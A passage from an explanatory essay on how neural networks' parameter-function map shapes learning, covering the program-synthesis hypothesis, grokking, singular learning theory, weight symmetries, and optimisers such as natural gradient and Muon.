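The first step treats the other details of the optimiser as second-order, and Furman says that whether this is justified is an empirical question. The evidence so far is mixed. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, well-initialised SGD clearly beat random sampling. In experiments by Das and colleagues, plain SGD depended strongly on the scale of the starting weights, but a standard training recipe did not. The premise therefore looks sounder for well-tuned training than for other training.

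The comparison with polynomials is less decisive than it looks, because Wilson's example suggests that ordinary polynomials may lack a good prior over their coefficients rather than a good parameter-function map.

The argument also leaves out the data, which enter through $\ell$. In the discussion of the essay, Furman agrees with Skalse that a bias towards simplicity is not enough unless real tasks have simple solutions. He also says the argument locates the mystery but does not resolve it.

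### Two programs for one function

Furman's picture has three levels:

$$\text{parameters} \;\to\; \text{effective program} \;\to\; \text{function}.$$

He compares a network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The architecture corresponds to the grid and the weights to the configuration. Every configuration file has the same length, but some configurations produce much simpler circuits than others. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without that limit, a single piece could be a table of all the answers.

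Modular addition shows why one might want the middle level. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so there are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs to add. A network could store every answer, which takes about 87,000 bits. Or it could treat the numbers as positions on a clock and add their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 9 o'clock is at 270° and five hours is 150°. They add up to 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The table and the clock method are different programs, but they compute the same function because they give the same answer for every pair.

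For modulus 113, the clock method places the number $a$ at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where the whole number $k$ is a frequency. It calculates the sine and cosine of both angles and combines them with identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos\bigl(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\bigr)$, which is 1 for the correct answer. With $k = 1$ alone, the two nearest wrong answers almost tie with it at 0.998. Averaging the scores for $k = 1$ and $k = 20$ lowers the best wrong score to 0.935, and using more frequencies can lower it further.

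Researchers found this method in the weights of a small transformer. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a version of the experiment in which the transformer trained on about 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of those right but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. The weights that represent the input numbers had little visible structure early in training, but around the time of the jump they came to place the numbers on circles at a few frequencies. Researchers also found the trigonometric identities in the later layers and confirmed each piece's role by removing it.

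This is strong evidence that a network can learn a method nobody gave it, but weaker evidence for a level between parameters and function, because the function changed too. Before the jump, the network was wrong on nearly all of the roughly 8,900 pairs it had not seen. A cleaner test would compare two networks that answer every pair correctly by different methods.

The example also fits awkwardly with the argument for the map. The network already fitted its training data, so the training error could not have driven the change. Furman attributes the change to weight decay, which is not part of $\ell(F(\theta))$. The map still matters because it determines how large the weights must be for each solution.

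### Where one program ends and another begins

Programs are discrete, while parameters vary continuously. *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that the smoothness of the parameter-function map seems to rule out dividing parameter space into regions with one program each. If the parameters move gradually from program A to program B, the network's behaviour also changes gradually, and no point along the way is a natural boundary. Furman calls this the representation problem.

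Two copies of the running example show the difficulty. Let

$$f(x) = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2,$$

with $a_1 = b_1 = 1$, and raise $a_2$ and $b_2$ together from 0 to 1. At the start the model ignores $x_2$, and at the end it adds the two inputs. When both weights equal $t$, the coefficient of $x_2$ is $t^2$, which is 0.0001 at $t = 0.01$ and 0.25 at $t = 0.5$. Nothing in the outputs marks the moment at which the model becomes a program for addition.

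But the function can change gradually across a sharp boundary in parameter space. The functional dimension is a whole number, so it can only change in jumps. In this example, it is 1 at $t = 0$ and 2 at every $t > 0$.

This is why degeneracy is Furman's main clue. His example is a dead neuron, one that never fires. A network with a dead neuron computes exactly the same function as a smaller network without it. If the neuron's bias rises slowly, the neuron begins to fire on some input at a definite value of the bias, although the network's output changes continuously. A network of fixed size can therefore gain or lose a working part as its parameters change. Algebraic geometry, the branch of mathematics that studies the solution sets of polynomial equations, has tools for describing such changes.

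Degeneracy also affects both SGD and Bayesian learning, and Furman suggests that in each case it favours networks with fewer working parts.

Trained networks are seldom exactly degenerate. At $t = 0.01$ the second input contributes almost nothing, yet the functional dimension is already 2. A practical definition of an effective program would therefore need a tolerance below which a part counts as absent, and different tolerances could give different programs.

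### Which paths the map offers

Even with a good definition of programs, one would still have to explain how gradient descent finds simple ones. There are $2^{100}$ bit strings of length 100, far too many to test one by one. Furman calls this the search problem. He starts from the fact that $\ell$ is convex, so it decreases all the way along a straight line through function space to the best function. Solving the search problem then depends on whether the parameter-function map provides parameter paths that follow such lines closely enough.

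The two-weight model $abx$ shows that such a path is not sufficient. Suppose $a = b = 0.01$ and the target slope is −1. Holding $a$ fixed while $b$ moves from 0.01 to −100 lowers the slope steadily from 0.0001 to −1, and the loss falls the whole way. Gradient flow instead keeps the two weights equal, so both shrink towards zero and the slope never becomes negative.

*Deep learning as program synthesis* conjectures that programs with shared structure lie close together in parameter space, and that simple programs lie on paths to complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program step by step instead of searching through every possible program. The conjecture fits the staged learning of two-layer networks and the staircase functions. Parity would be a case where the intermediate steps are missing. Furman calls the conjecture speculative, and nobody has defined what makes two programs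 neighbours.

### Turing machines with continuous programs

Several researchers have tried to make the link between programs and parameters exact, starting with models simpler than neural networks. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its program is a table of rules, one for each combination of current state and symbol being read. Each rule gives a symbol to write, a new state and a direction to move.

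Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, replaced each entry of the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. Whenever the machine looks up an entry, it draws one at random from its distribution. These tables form a continuous parameter space, and ordinary programs are the corners where every draw is certain.

They proved a ceiling on the learning coefficient $\lambda$, the exponent that measures how fast the volume of near-solutions shrinks. If $M$ states and $N$ symbols are available,

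$$\lambda \le \tfrac12 (M+N)\,c ,$$

where $c$ is the smallest product of states and symbols that any program for the task uses. With ten of each available, there are 100 rules and 2,000 parameters, so a regular model would have $\lambda = 1{,}000$. If some program needs only two states and three symbols, it uses six rules, and $\lambda$ is at most 60. The other 94 rules can take any values without affecting the result, much like the unused neurons in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues.

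The theorem implies that a task with a short program must have a low $\lambda$, but a low $\lambda$ does not show that a short program exists. Furman similarly warns that a preference for low learning coefficients does not by itself establish a preference for simplicity. For a 30-parameter machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, Clift and colleagues roughly estimated $\lambda$ at between 3.2 and 8.1, compared with 15 for a regular model.

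Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, related the shape of the loss around a program to what happens when the machine misreads a rule. For each parameter $i$ and input $x$, let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that kind makes the output wrong. They proved that the curvature of a function closely related to the loss is

$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\bigr].$$

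If two kinds of misreading always spoil the same outputs in the same proportions, some combined change to the two parameters produces no curvature. When one program that looks for an A ran for two steps on six possible inputs, only 4 of the 30 directions were curved. The flat directions reflect which rules the program uses and how their effects overlap.

A Bayesian learner can therefore prefer one program to another even when both compute the same function. In a variant of the running example, $f(x) = a^2bx$, the parameters $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both give the zero function. If zero is the correct slope, the excess loss behaves like $b^2$ near the first point and $a^4$ near the second, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 at the first and 1/4 at the second. With 10,000 examples, the region around $(0, 1)$ becomes $10{,}000^{1/4} = 10$ times more probable relative to the region around $(1, 0)$, ignoring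 constant factors.

The preferred program need not be the shortest. Murfet and Troiani show that correcting errors while a program runs makes many low-order terms of $H$ vanish, which lowers the upper bound on $\lambda$. Error correction usually requires extra code, so $\lambda$ seems to measure robustness more than length. The geometry also depends on which universal machine is used, how it is made continuous and how many steps it runs. These results concern Bayesian learning with noisy Turing machines, and it is still a hypothesis that they extend to trained neural networks.

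### Program length, weight size and circuits

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an upper bound on prediction error that applies directly to Bayesian learning with neural networks and also covers data unlike the training data. The post builds on the standard guarantee for Solomonoff induction, which is that the learner's total expected error, in bits, stays below the length of the shortest program that generates the data. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total stays below 1,000 bits even over a million predictions. But such a bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so a learner could predict almost perfectly during training and make most of its errors after the data change.

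*Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, gives the intuition that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, resembles Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. It treats SGD as a way to approximate this process with little compute, but pseudorandom functions make this step doubtful. A commenter on the sketch adds that the usual extension from a list of programs to continuous weights relies on the same bell-curve approximation that fails for singular models.

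Musat (2026) connects program length to the size of the weights. The theorem covers looped networks, which also reuse their weights, and limits every weight to a fixed precision. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the smallest possible weight norm approaches

$$\frac{K}{\log K}$$

as $K$ grows. The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight carries information as well. With $K$ equal to a million bits and logarithms in base 2, the norm is about 50,000. This gives one reason why weight decay might favour short programs, though the theorem describes the smallest norm that exists, not the one that training reaches.

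*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) measures complexity by circuit size instead of program length. The circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, and the networks are ResNets. Jacot defines a complexity $R(\theta)$ for the parameters and proves bounds in both directions. A ResNet with small $R$ can lose most of its connections and become a small circuit, and a small circuit can be turned into a ResNet with small $R$ if the function it approximates is sufficiently continuous. The two bounds don't quite meet. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising $R$ guarantees only a circuit of at most a million gates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

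A simpler measure, which motivates $R$, multiplies the size of each parameter by the sensitivity of the output to it, and adds up the results. For $abx$ at $x = 1$ this gives

$$|a|\,|b| + |b|\,|a| = 2|ab| .$$

The value is 12 at both $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$, whereas the sum of squared weights is 13 at the first and 37 at the second. A measure of program complexity should probably also be the same at both points, since rescaling the weights hardly seems to change the method.

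Finding the smallest circuit for a task is notoriously hard, and no known algorithm does much better than brute force. Jacot also found a reason to hope that the search is easier for functions where halving the error can require more than four times as many gates. For these functions, circuit complexity becomes convex up to a constant factor, so the complexity of a sum is at most a constant times the sum of the complexities, and convex problems are often tractable. Proving that gradient descent finds a near-minimal circuit remains a goal for future work, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether practical optimisers minimise this kind of norm at all.

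### Objections to the middle level

In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a reader named Artemy objects that a network with its weights is already a program. He argues that generalisation depends only on the function the network computes, so a lookup table and a trigonometric algorithm that give the same answers generalise equally well. He therefore thinks the hypothesis would be clearer as a claim about simple functions.

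Furman replies that a function is simple if some short program computes it, but gradient descent has no access to that program unless the network implements it. Training acts on the current implementation and its surroundings. Two networks that compute the same function can have different gradients, so they can learn different things next.

Artemy is right about the test error of a finished network, and Furman is right that the function does not determine how training continues. But the tangent kernel already describes how training differs between networks with the same function, without reference to programs. An effective program would not determine how training continues either. The parameters $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$ differ only by rescaling, so a reasonable definition would give them the same program, yet the slope changes almost three times as fast at $(1, 6)$. Programs would become useful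 as a middle level if they predicted something hard to obtain from the function or the kernel, such as which new task a network will learn quickly.

No such prediction is possible while the term is undefined. Furman acknowledges that his hypothesis requires a geometric definition of program space, which does not yet exist, and that readers can mostly rely on recognising a program when they see one. One commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory asks what else networks could be doing, if not building solutions from reusable parts. This is a problem for the hypothesis, which would explain little if it ruled out no alternative. Furman answers that it rules out the common view of networks as black boxes whose weights have no particular meaning.

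The evidence against that view is strongest in networks that are easy to interpret. Furman attributes the clarity of the modular-addition result partly to a shallow network and heavy regularisation. His example from a realistic network is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced how later neurons combine earlier ones. A neuron that responds to dog heads takes input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Convolutional networks like this one have sparse connections, which makes them easier to interpret. Furman concedes that such complete and unambiguous results are very rare, and that researchers can usually explain only a small part of a language model with existing tools.

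He argues that this scarcity need not count against the hypothesis. In one study, researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running Atari games. They could record from and disable individual transistors, but they could not work out how the processor operated, even though it was executing programs. Networks may similarly organise their computations at a level that current tools miss. The analogy explains why researchers might fail to find a program that exists, but they would also find none if no program existed. Success on a task is also not enough to show that a network has assembled a program for it, because Turnbull and Simon found that fixed-kernel methods can learn a simple in-context task without learning new features.

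## Changing the map by design

If the parameter-function map causes some feature of training, changing the map should change that feature. This experiment is most informative when the data, the loss and the set of functions the network can express stay the same. Even then, changing the map usually affects both how fast the network learns and which solution it finds.

Suppose we freeze $a$ at a nonzero constant $c$ in the two-weight model $abx$ and train only $b$. The model $f(x) = cbx$ still expresses every line through the origin, but it no longer has the symmetry, because each slope corresponds to exactly one value of $b$. At $x = 1$ the tangent kernel, which sets how fast the output changes during training, is $c^2$. With $c = 10$ the slope changes 100 times as fast as in $wx$, and with $c = 0.1$ it changes 1/100 as fast. Someone who compared one of these models with $abx$ could easily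 mistake an effect of the frozen value for an effect of the missing symmetry.

### Removing symmetries

Symmetries cause trouble when someone averages the parameters of two trained networks. Both $(2, 3)$ and $(-2, -3)$ give $abx$ a slope of 6, but their average is $(0, 0)$, which gives a slope of 0. If $a$ is fixed at 1, every run ends at $b = 6$, and so does the average. In larger networks, two runs may learn similar neurons in different positions, so averaging mixes unrelated neurons.

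Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built networks that lack most of these symmetries. Their more successful method freezes a few of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, in a different pattern for each neuron, so two neurons can no longer swap places. All runs share the same frozen values, and the other weights start at random and train as usual. Their second method uses an activation function that mixes the neurons of a layer through a fixed random matrix. They compared both methods with Git Re-Basin, which searches for the permutation of neurons that best aligns two ordinary trained networks.

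The table shows how far the test loss halfway between two networks exceeds the average loss of the two.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Aligned afterwards | Mixing activation | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | About 0 | 0.12 | About 0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider, CIFAR10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

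Closeness between the frozen-weight networks does not fully explain why they interpolated well. In a larger set of small ResNets, their weights were further apart on average than those of ordinary networks. Lim and colleagues also followed the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights in 300 ResNets of each kind. The loss fell steadily along this line in every frozen-weight network but in only 26% of the ordinary ones.

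Removing symmetries was also expected to help Bayesian training, because a common method approximates the posterior by a single bell curve, which fits badly when symmetry gives the posterior many separate peaks. Freezing some weights to remove symmetries raised the CIFAR10 test accuracy of a 16-layer fully connected network from 13.5% to 55.2%. With eight layers, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 57.1%, and a 20-layer ResNet did not improve. The eight-layer network also has a vast number of symmetries, so they are unlikely to be the whole reason the 16-layer network did so badly without frozen weights. Freezing weights may have made the deep network easier to optimise in some other way.

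Freezing weights also slowed training and lowered accuracy. Ordinary ResNets took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy, while the most asymmetric ones took up to 72. In the larger set, average test accuracy was 73.8% for ordinary networks and 64.0% for frozen-weight ones. Some of the smoother loss curves may therefore come from networks that had learned less.

Another result suggests that the intervention changed more than permutation symmetry. Lim and colleagues trained models to predict a classifier's accuracy from its weights. The output of one of these models does not depend on the order of the neurons, so permutation symmetry cannot affect it. Its predictions still improved on frozen-weight networks, with $R^2$ rising from 0.86 to 0.94.

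### Approximate symmetries

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, separated the effect of the missing symmetry from the effect of the frozen weights' size. When they froze the same pattern of weights at zero, neurons could no longer swap places exactly, but averaging two networks worked about as badly as it does for ordinary networks, and realigning the neurons helped about as much. Averaging without realignment worked only when the frozen weights were large.

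They explain this by approximate symmetries. A neuron that cannot read one pixel can often recover the same information from neighbouring pixels, so two neurons with different missing inputs can still exchange roles on real data. The exchange may require larger weights. If a signal is ten times weaker in one input than in another, a neuron that reads only the weaker copy needs a weight ten times as large, and weight decay then favours using the other neuron for that role. Large frozen weights have a stronger effect, because each neuron has to cancel its own frozen part before it can take over another neuron's role.

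The strength of this effect depends on the data. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons and large frozen weights on synthetic data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 independent directions. Training accuracy was 46, 16 and 6 percentage points lower at the midpoint than at the ends, respectively. With only two directions, many neurons have similar frozen parts and can swap with little effect on the network's output. In another test, they froze weights at zero and changed only how the data spread two underlying numbers over 20 inputs. Averaging worked when each number appeared in one input and failed when each appeared in ten. The network's exact symmetries were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the difference.

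Large frozen weights are the intervention that makes networks easiest to average, but they also limit feature learning. Bürgin and colleagues proved that when these weights dominate, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to a model with fixed random features and cannot approximate certain functions well.

Other work supports a limited role for exact symmetry. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports that a larger learning rate leads to broader basins, in which two networks are easier to combine after alignment. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) found posteriors with several peaks that correspond to different predictions, and symmetries cannot produce such differences. In *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles*, Chernov and Novitskij (2025) averaged the outputs of up to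 64 networks instead of their weights. On five datasets, frozen-weight networks gained more from this than ordinary ones, although a single frozen-weight network was sometimes worse than a single ordinary one. Runs with the same frozen weights therefore still learn usefully different functions.

### Symmetry and weight decay

Symmetry can also interact with weight decay to switch off parts of a network. For $abx$ with target slope $s > 0$ and weight decay of strength $\gamma$, the loss at $x = 1$ is

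$$\tfrac12(s - ab)^2 + \gamma(a^2 + b^2).$$

Among all weights with slope $p$, the smallest value of $a^2 + b^2$ is $2|p|$. The best slope is therefore $s - 2\gamma$, or zero if $s$ is below $2\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a target slope of $s = 0.015$ gives a slope of exactly zero, whereas the model $wx$ with the same weight decay gives a slope of 0.0147.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, call such states collapses. To prevent them, they add a small fixed random vector to the parameters before the network uses them, but apply weight decay to the parameters without it. This only shifts the fibres, but weight decay now penalises symmetric copies by different amounts, and the origin in $abx$ is no longer a critical point. In a model with 200 products like $ab$, both plain SGD and weight freezing collapsed, but the shifted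 version did not.

The benefit depends on whether collapse was a problem. A small shift made almost no difference to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10. In a network that learned from unlabelled CIFAR100 images, it raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the last layer's features from 22% to about 32%, but features from an earlier layer already gave 47% without the shift. Collapse can also be useful. Weight decay on $abx$ acts like an L1 penalty on the slope, which helps when most inputs are irrelevant.

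### Correcting for the map in the optimiser

Instead of changing the map, one can design an optimiser that compensates for it. Ordinary gradient descent chooses the step $\delta$ that minimises

$$\nabla_\theta L^\top \delta + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

so it trades a lower loss against distance in parameter space. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, measures how far the function moves instead. To first order, the outputs change by $J\delta$. Replacing $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ by $\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

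$$J^\top J\,\delta = -\eta\,J^\top\nabla_f\ell .$$

The shortest solution is $\delta = -\eta J^+\nabla_f\ell$, where $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The outputs then change by

$$J\delta = -\eta\,JJ^+\nabla_f\ell .$$

The matrix $JJ^+$ removes any part of the desired change that no small step can produce and leaves the rest unchanged. Under gradient descent, the tangent kernel $K$ replaces $JJ^+$ and scales some directions more than others.

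For $abx$ with $x = y = 1$, the Jacobian is $(b, a)$ and the step is

$$\delta = \frac{\eta(1-ab)}{a^2+b^2}\,(b, a).$$

Multiplying by the Jacobian cancels the denominator, so the slope changes by $\eta(1-ab)$ to first order, as in $wx$. This holds everywhere except the origin, where the Jacobian and the step are both zero. In continuous time, the slope in both models gets halfway from near zero to the target in 0.7 units of time. This is true even if the weights start at $(0.01, 0.0099)$ and the target is −1, a case where ordinary gradient flow takes 9.9 units.

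This result fails for finite steps near the origin. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula moves each weight from 0.01 to about 5.01, so the output jumps to about 25 instead of rising to 0.1. Practitioners prevent this by damping, which adds a small constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.01 reduces the new output to about 0.012, but the output's speed then depends on the weights again. The exact method is also impractical for large networks, because $J^\top J$ has a trillion entries for a million parameters.

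### Limiting how far a step moves the function

A cheaper approach limits how much each layer's step can change the function. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, changing $W$ by $\Delta$ changes the output by at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $\Delta$ stretches any vector. Suppose the gradient for $W$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$. Among all steps with spectral norm $s$, the one that lowers the loss fastest, to first order, is

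$$\Delta = -s\,UV^\top .$$

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this rule to a running average of the gradients and approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications. The modular norm, which Tim Large, Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues proposed the same year, combines limits for separate layers into one limit for the whole network. In the function $abx$, if both weights are at most 1 in size and each moves by at most $s$, the slope $ab$ changes by at most $2s + s^2$.

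Each weight in $abx$ is a one-by-one matrix, so without the running average, Muon's rule moves each weight by $s$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. If both weights start at 0.01 and $s = 0.1$, the slope $ab$ passes 0.5 after seven steps. If they start at 0.001, it reaches 0.49 in the same number of steps. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would need about 24 more steps from the smaller start than from the larger one.

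Muon's rule only partly corrects for the map. The slope changes 2.8 times as fast at $(1, 6)$ as at $(2, 3)$ under gradient descent, 1.4 times as fast under Muon's rule, and equally fast under the natural gradient.

Muon's rule can also reverse the order of learning. In the earlier example with two products and targets of 1 and 0.25, gradient flow learned the larger target first. If the weights form diagonal matrices, Muon's rule makes all four weights grow at the same rate, so the product with the smaller target passes half its target after four steps and the other after seven. Any change in generalisation could therefore come from the order of learning as well as its speed.

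In 2025, Moonshot AI reported that Muon trained language models to the same loss as AdamW with about half the computation, and the company used a version of Muon to train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. In experiments by Das and colleagues at a low learning rate, Muon was much less sensitive than SGD to the starting scale. This fits the idea that correcting for the map makes the starting point within a fibre matter less, but AdamW, which lacks Muon's matrix rule, was about as insensitive.

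### Choosing the most probable function

In Bayesian terms, training with weight decay and a suitable loss searches for the parameter vector with the highest posterior density under a Gaussian prior on the weights. But this density depends on the choice of coordinates, because it is probability per unit of volume and volume changes with them.

In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a curve that contains a bump of height $h = e^\theta$, where $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Before any data, the most probable $\theta$ is 0, which gives a height of 1. The density of $h$ is the density of $\theta$ divided by $h$, and peaks at $e^{-1.44} \approx 0.24$. The two densities give every range of heights the same probability but peak at different heights. A suitable change of coordinates can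 make any parameter setting the most probable one.

Qiu and colleagues therefore tried to find the most probable function directly. Their objective is

$$\log p(\text{data}\mid f_\theta) + \log p(\theta) - \tfrac12\log\det \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[J_\theta(x)^\top J_\theta(x)\bigr].$$

The last term corrects for how the map stretches volume, and it favours parameters that can move without changing the function much. On synthetic curves made of waves, this method had lower test error than ordinary training when the prior and noise level matched how the data were generated. It underfitted badly when the assumed noise was ten times the true noise.

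The exact objective fails for neural networks because the determinant is zero wherever a symmetry leaves the parameters unchanged, for example where two neurons are identical. The density is infinite at these parameters, so they maximize the objective whatever the data are.

For $abx$, the determinant is zero everywhere because of rescaling, but the density of the slope $s$ can be calculated directly. With weights drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, it is $\tfrac12\ln(1/|s|)$, which is infinite at zero. If the slope is then measured as 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, the posterior probability that it lies within 0.01 of zero is below $10^{-21}$. The posterior density at zero is still infinite, so the "most probable function" is the one with zero slope, which the data have almost ruled out.

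Adding a small constant to the matrix removes the infinities. For large networks, Qiu and colleagues simplified the correction to a penalty on how much the outputs change when the weights change slightly at random. The penalty reduced error on seven of eight small regression datasets. When they adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 to CIFAR10, accuracy rose only from 96.3% to 96.4%, while calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. The result depends on which inputs one uses to measure changes in the function, so the method replaces an arbitrary choice of coordinates with a choice of inputs, which is easier to justify.

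### Generating the weights from a short vector

A more drastic intervention replaces the coordinates altogether. Sen and Mukherjee (2026), in *Mapping Networks*, train a short vector $z$ and use it to generate all the weights of a target network:

$$\theta = \sigma\bigl(W(z)\,z + b\bigr).$$

The matrix $W(z)$ starts with fixed random entries, and each entry shifts slightly with one component of $z$. Training changes only $z$.

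| Target network | Trained numbers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger convolutional network, trained directly | 537,994 | 99.32% | 92.89% |
| Same network, weights generated from $z$ | 2,072 | 99.56% | 93.91% |
| Smaller convolutional network, trained directly | 108,618 | 98.69% | 90.40% |
| Same network, weights generated from $z$ | 2,048 | 98.66% | 91.88% |

Using a separate short vector for each layer gave somewhat better results. On Celeb-DF, a deepfake-detection dataset, training 2,048 numbers raised the larger network's accuracy from 83.1% to 88.9%. On street scenes, the network with generated weights labelled more pixels correctly, but its average overlap with the true regions was lower (0.46 against 0.50). Rare objects count for more in the overlap measure than in pixel accuracy.

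These tests don't isolate the effect of the new coordinates, because Sen and Mukherjee also added three terms to the loss, including one that penalises large changes in the output when $z$ changes slightly. Without these terms, the single-vector version of the smaller network scored 87.9% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 90.4% for direct training. The layer-by-layer version still reached 91.1% without them, using 2,688 trained numbers, so the extra terms don't account for all of the improvement. But the tables have no error bars, and they list two accuracies, 93.35% and 94.08%, for what appears to be the same layer-by-layer setting. The target networks are also tiny by current standards, apart from a ResNet-50 that Sen and Mukherjee fine-tuned.

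*Mapping Networks* also equates its headline 99.5% reduction in trained numbers with "500×". A 99.5% reduction is 200×, though some of its experiments do reach 500×. Training fewer numbers doesn't necessarily save memory either, because the fixed matrix that turns 2,072 numbers into 537,994 weights has 1.1 billion entries if stored in full.

*Mapping Networks* also proves that a suitable generator exists if good weights lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface. The proof builds the generator around the optimal weights, which nobody knows before training, so it gives little reason to expect a random generator to work. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

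The method also changes which functions the network can express. For example, generating both weights of $abx$ from a single number $z$, with $a = 0.6z$ and $b = 0.8z$, gives a slope of $0.48z^2$, which can never be negative. The shifts in $W(z)$ make the real method more flexible, but varying 2,072 numbers still covers only a small part of a 537,994-dimensional space. Better test accuracy could come from this restriction, the extra loss terms or a different training path.

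### Separating speed from bias

Small models can separate these causes. One example is $f(x) = c_1b_1x_1 + c_2b_2x_2$, with $c_1$ and $c_2$ frozen, $b_1$ and $b_2$ initialized at zero, and a single training example, $x = (2, 1)$, $y = 2$. Gradient descent finds the slopes $(0.8, 0.4)$ when $c = (1, 1)$ and about $(0.31, 1.38)$ when $c = (1, 3)$. Both versions lack symmetries and express the same functions, so the frozen values alone change which solution training finds. The frozen-weight experiments should therefore be interpreted with caution, because freezing removes symmetries and rescales the map at the same time.

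The diagonal network of Woodworth and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison. Its slopes are $u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and when all its weights start at $\alpha = 0.01$, ordinary gradient flow on this example reaches $(0.995, 0.010)$. If we instead use the natural gradient and measure changes in the function only on the training example, every step points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient and differs only in length, so training follows the same path to the same solution at a different speed.

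If one instead measures changes over all inputs, with the two inputs uncorrelated and equally variable, the slopes move in a straight line to $(0.8, 0.4)$, whatever $\alpha$ is. The architecture, data, loss and starting weights are the same in both cases. The first correction changes only the speed, while the second also removes the map's preference for sparse solutions. In this example, at least, the map causes that preference through how it turns parameter steps into changes on inputs outside the training set.
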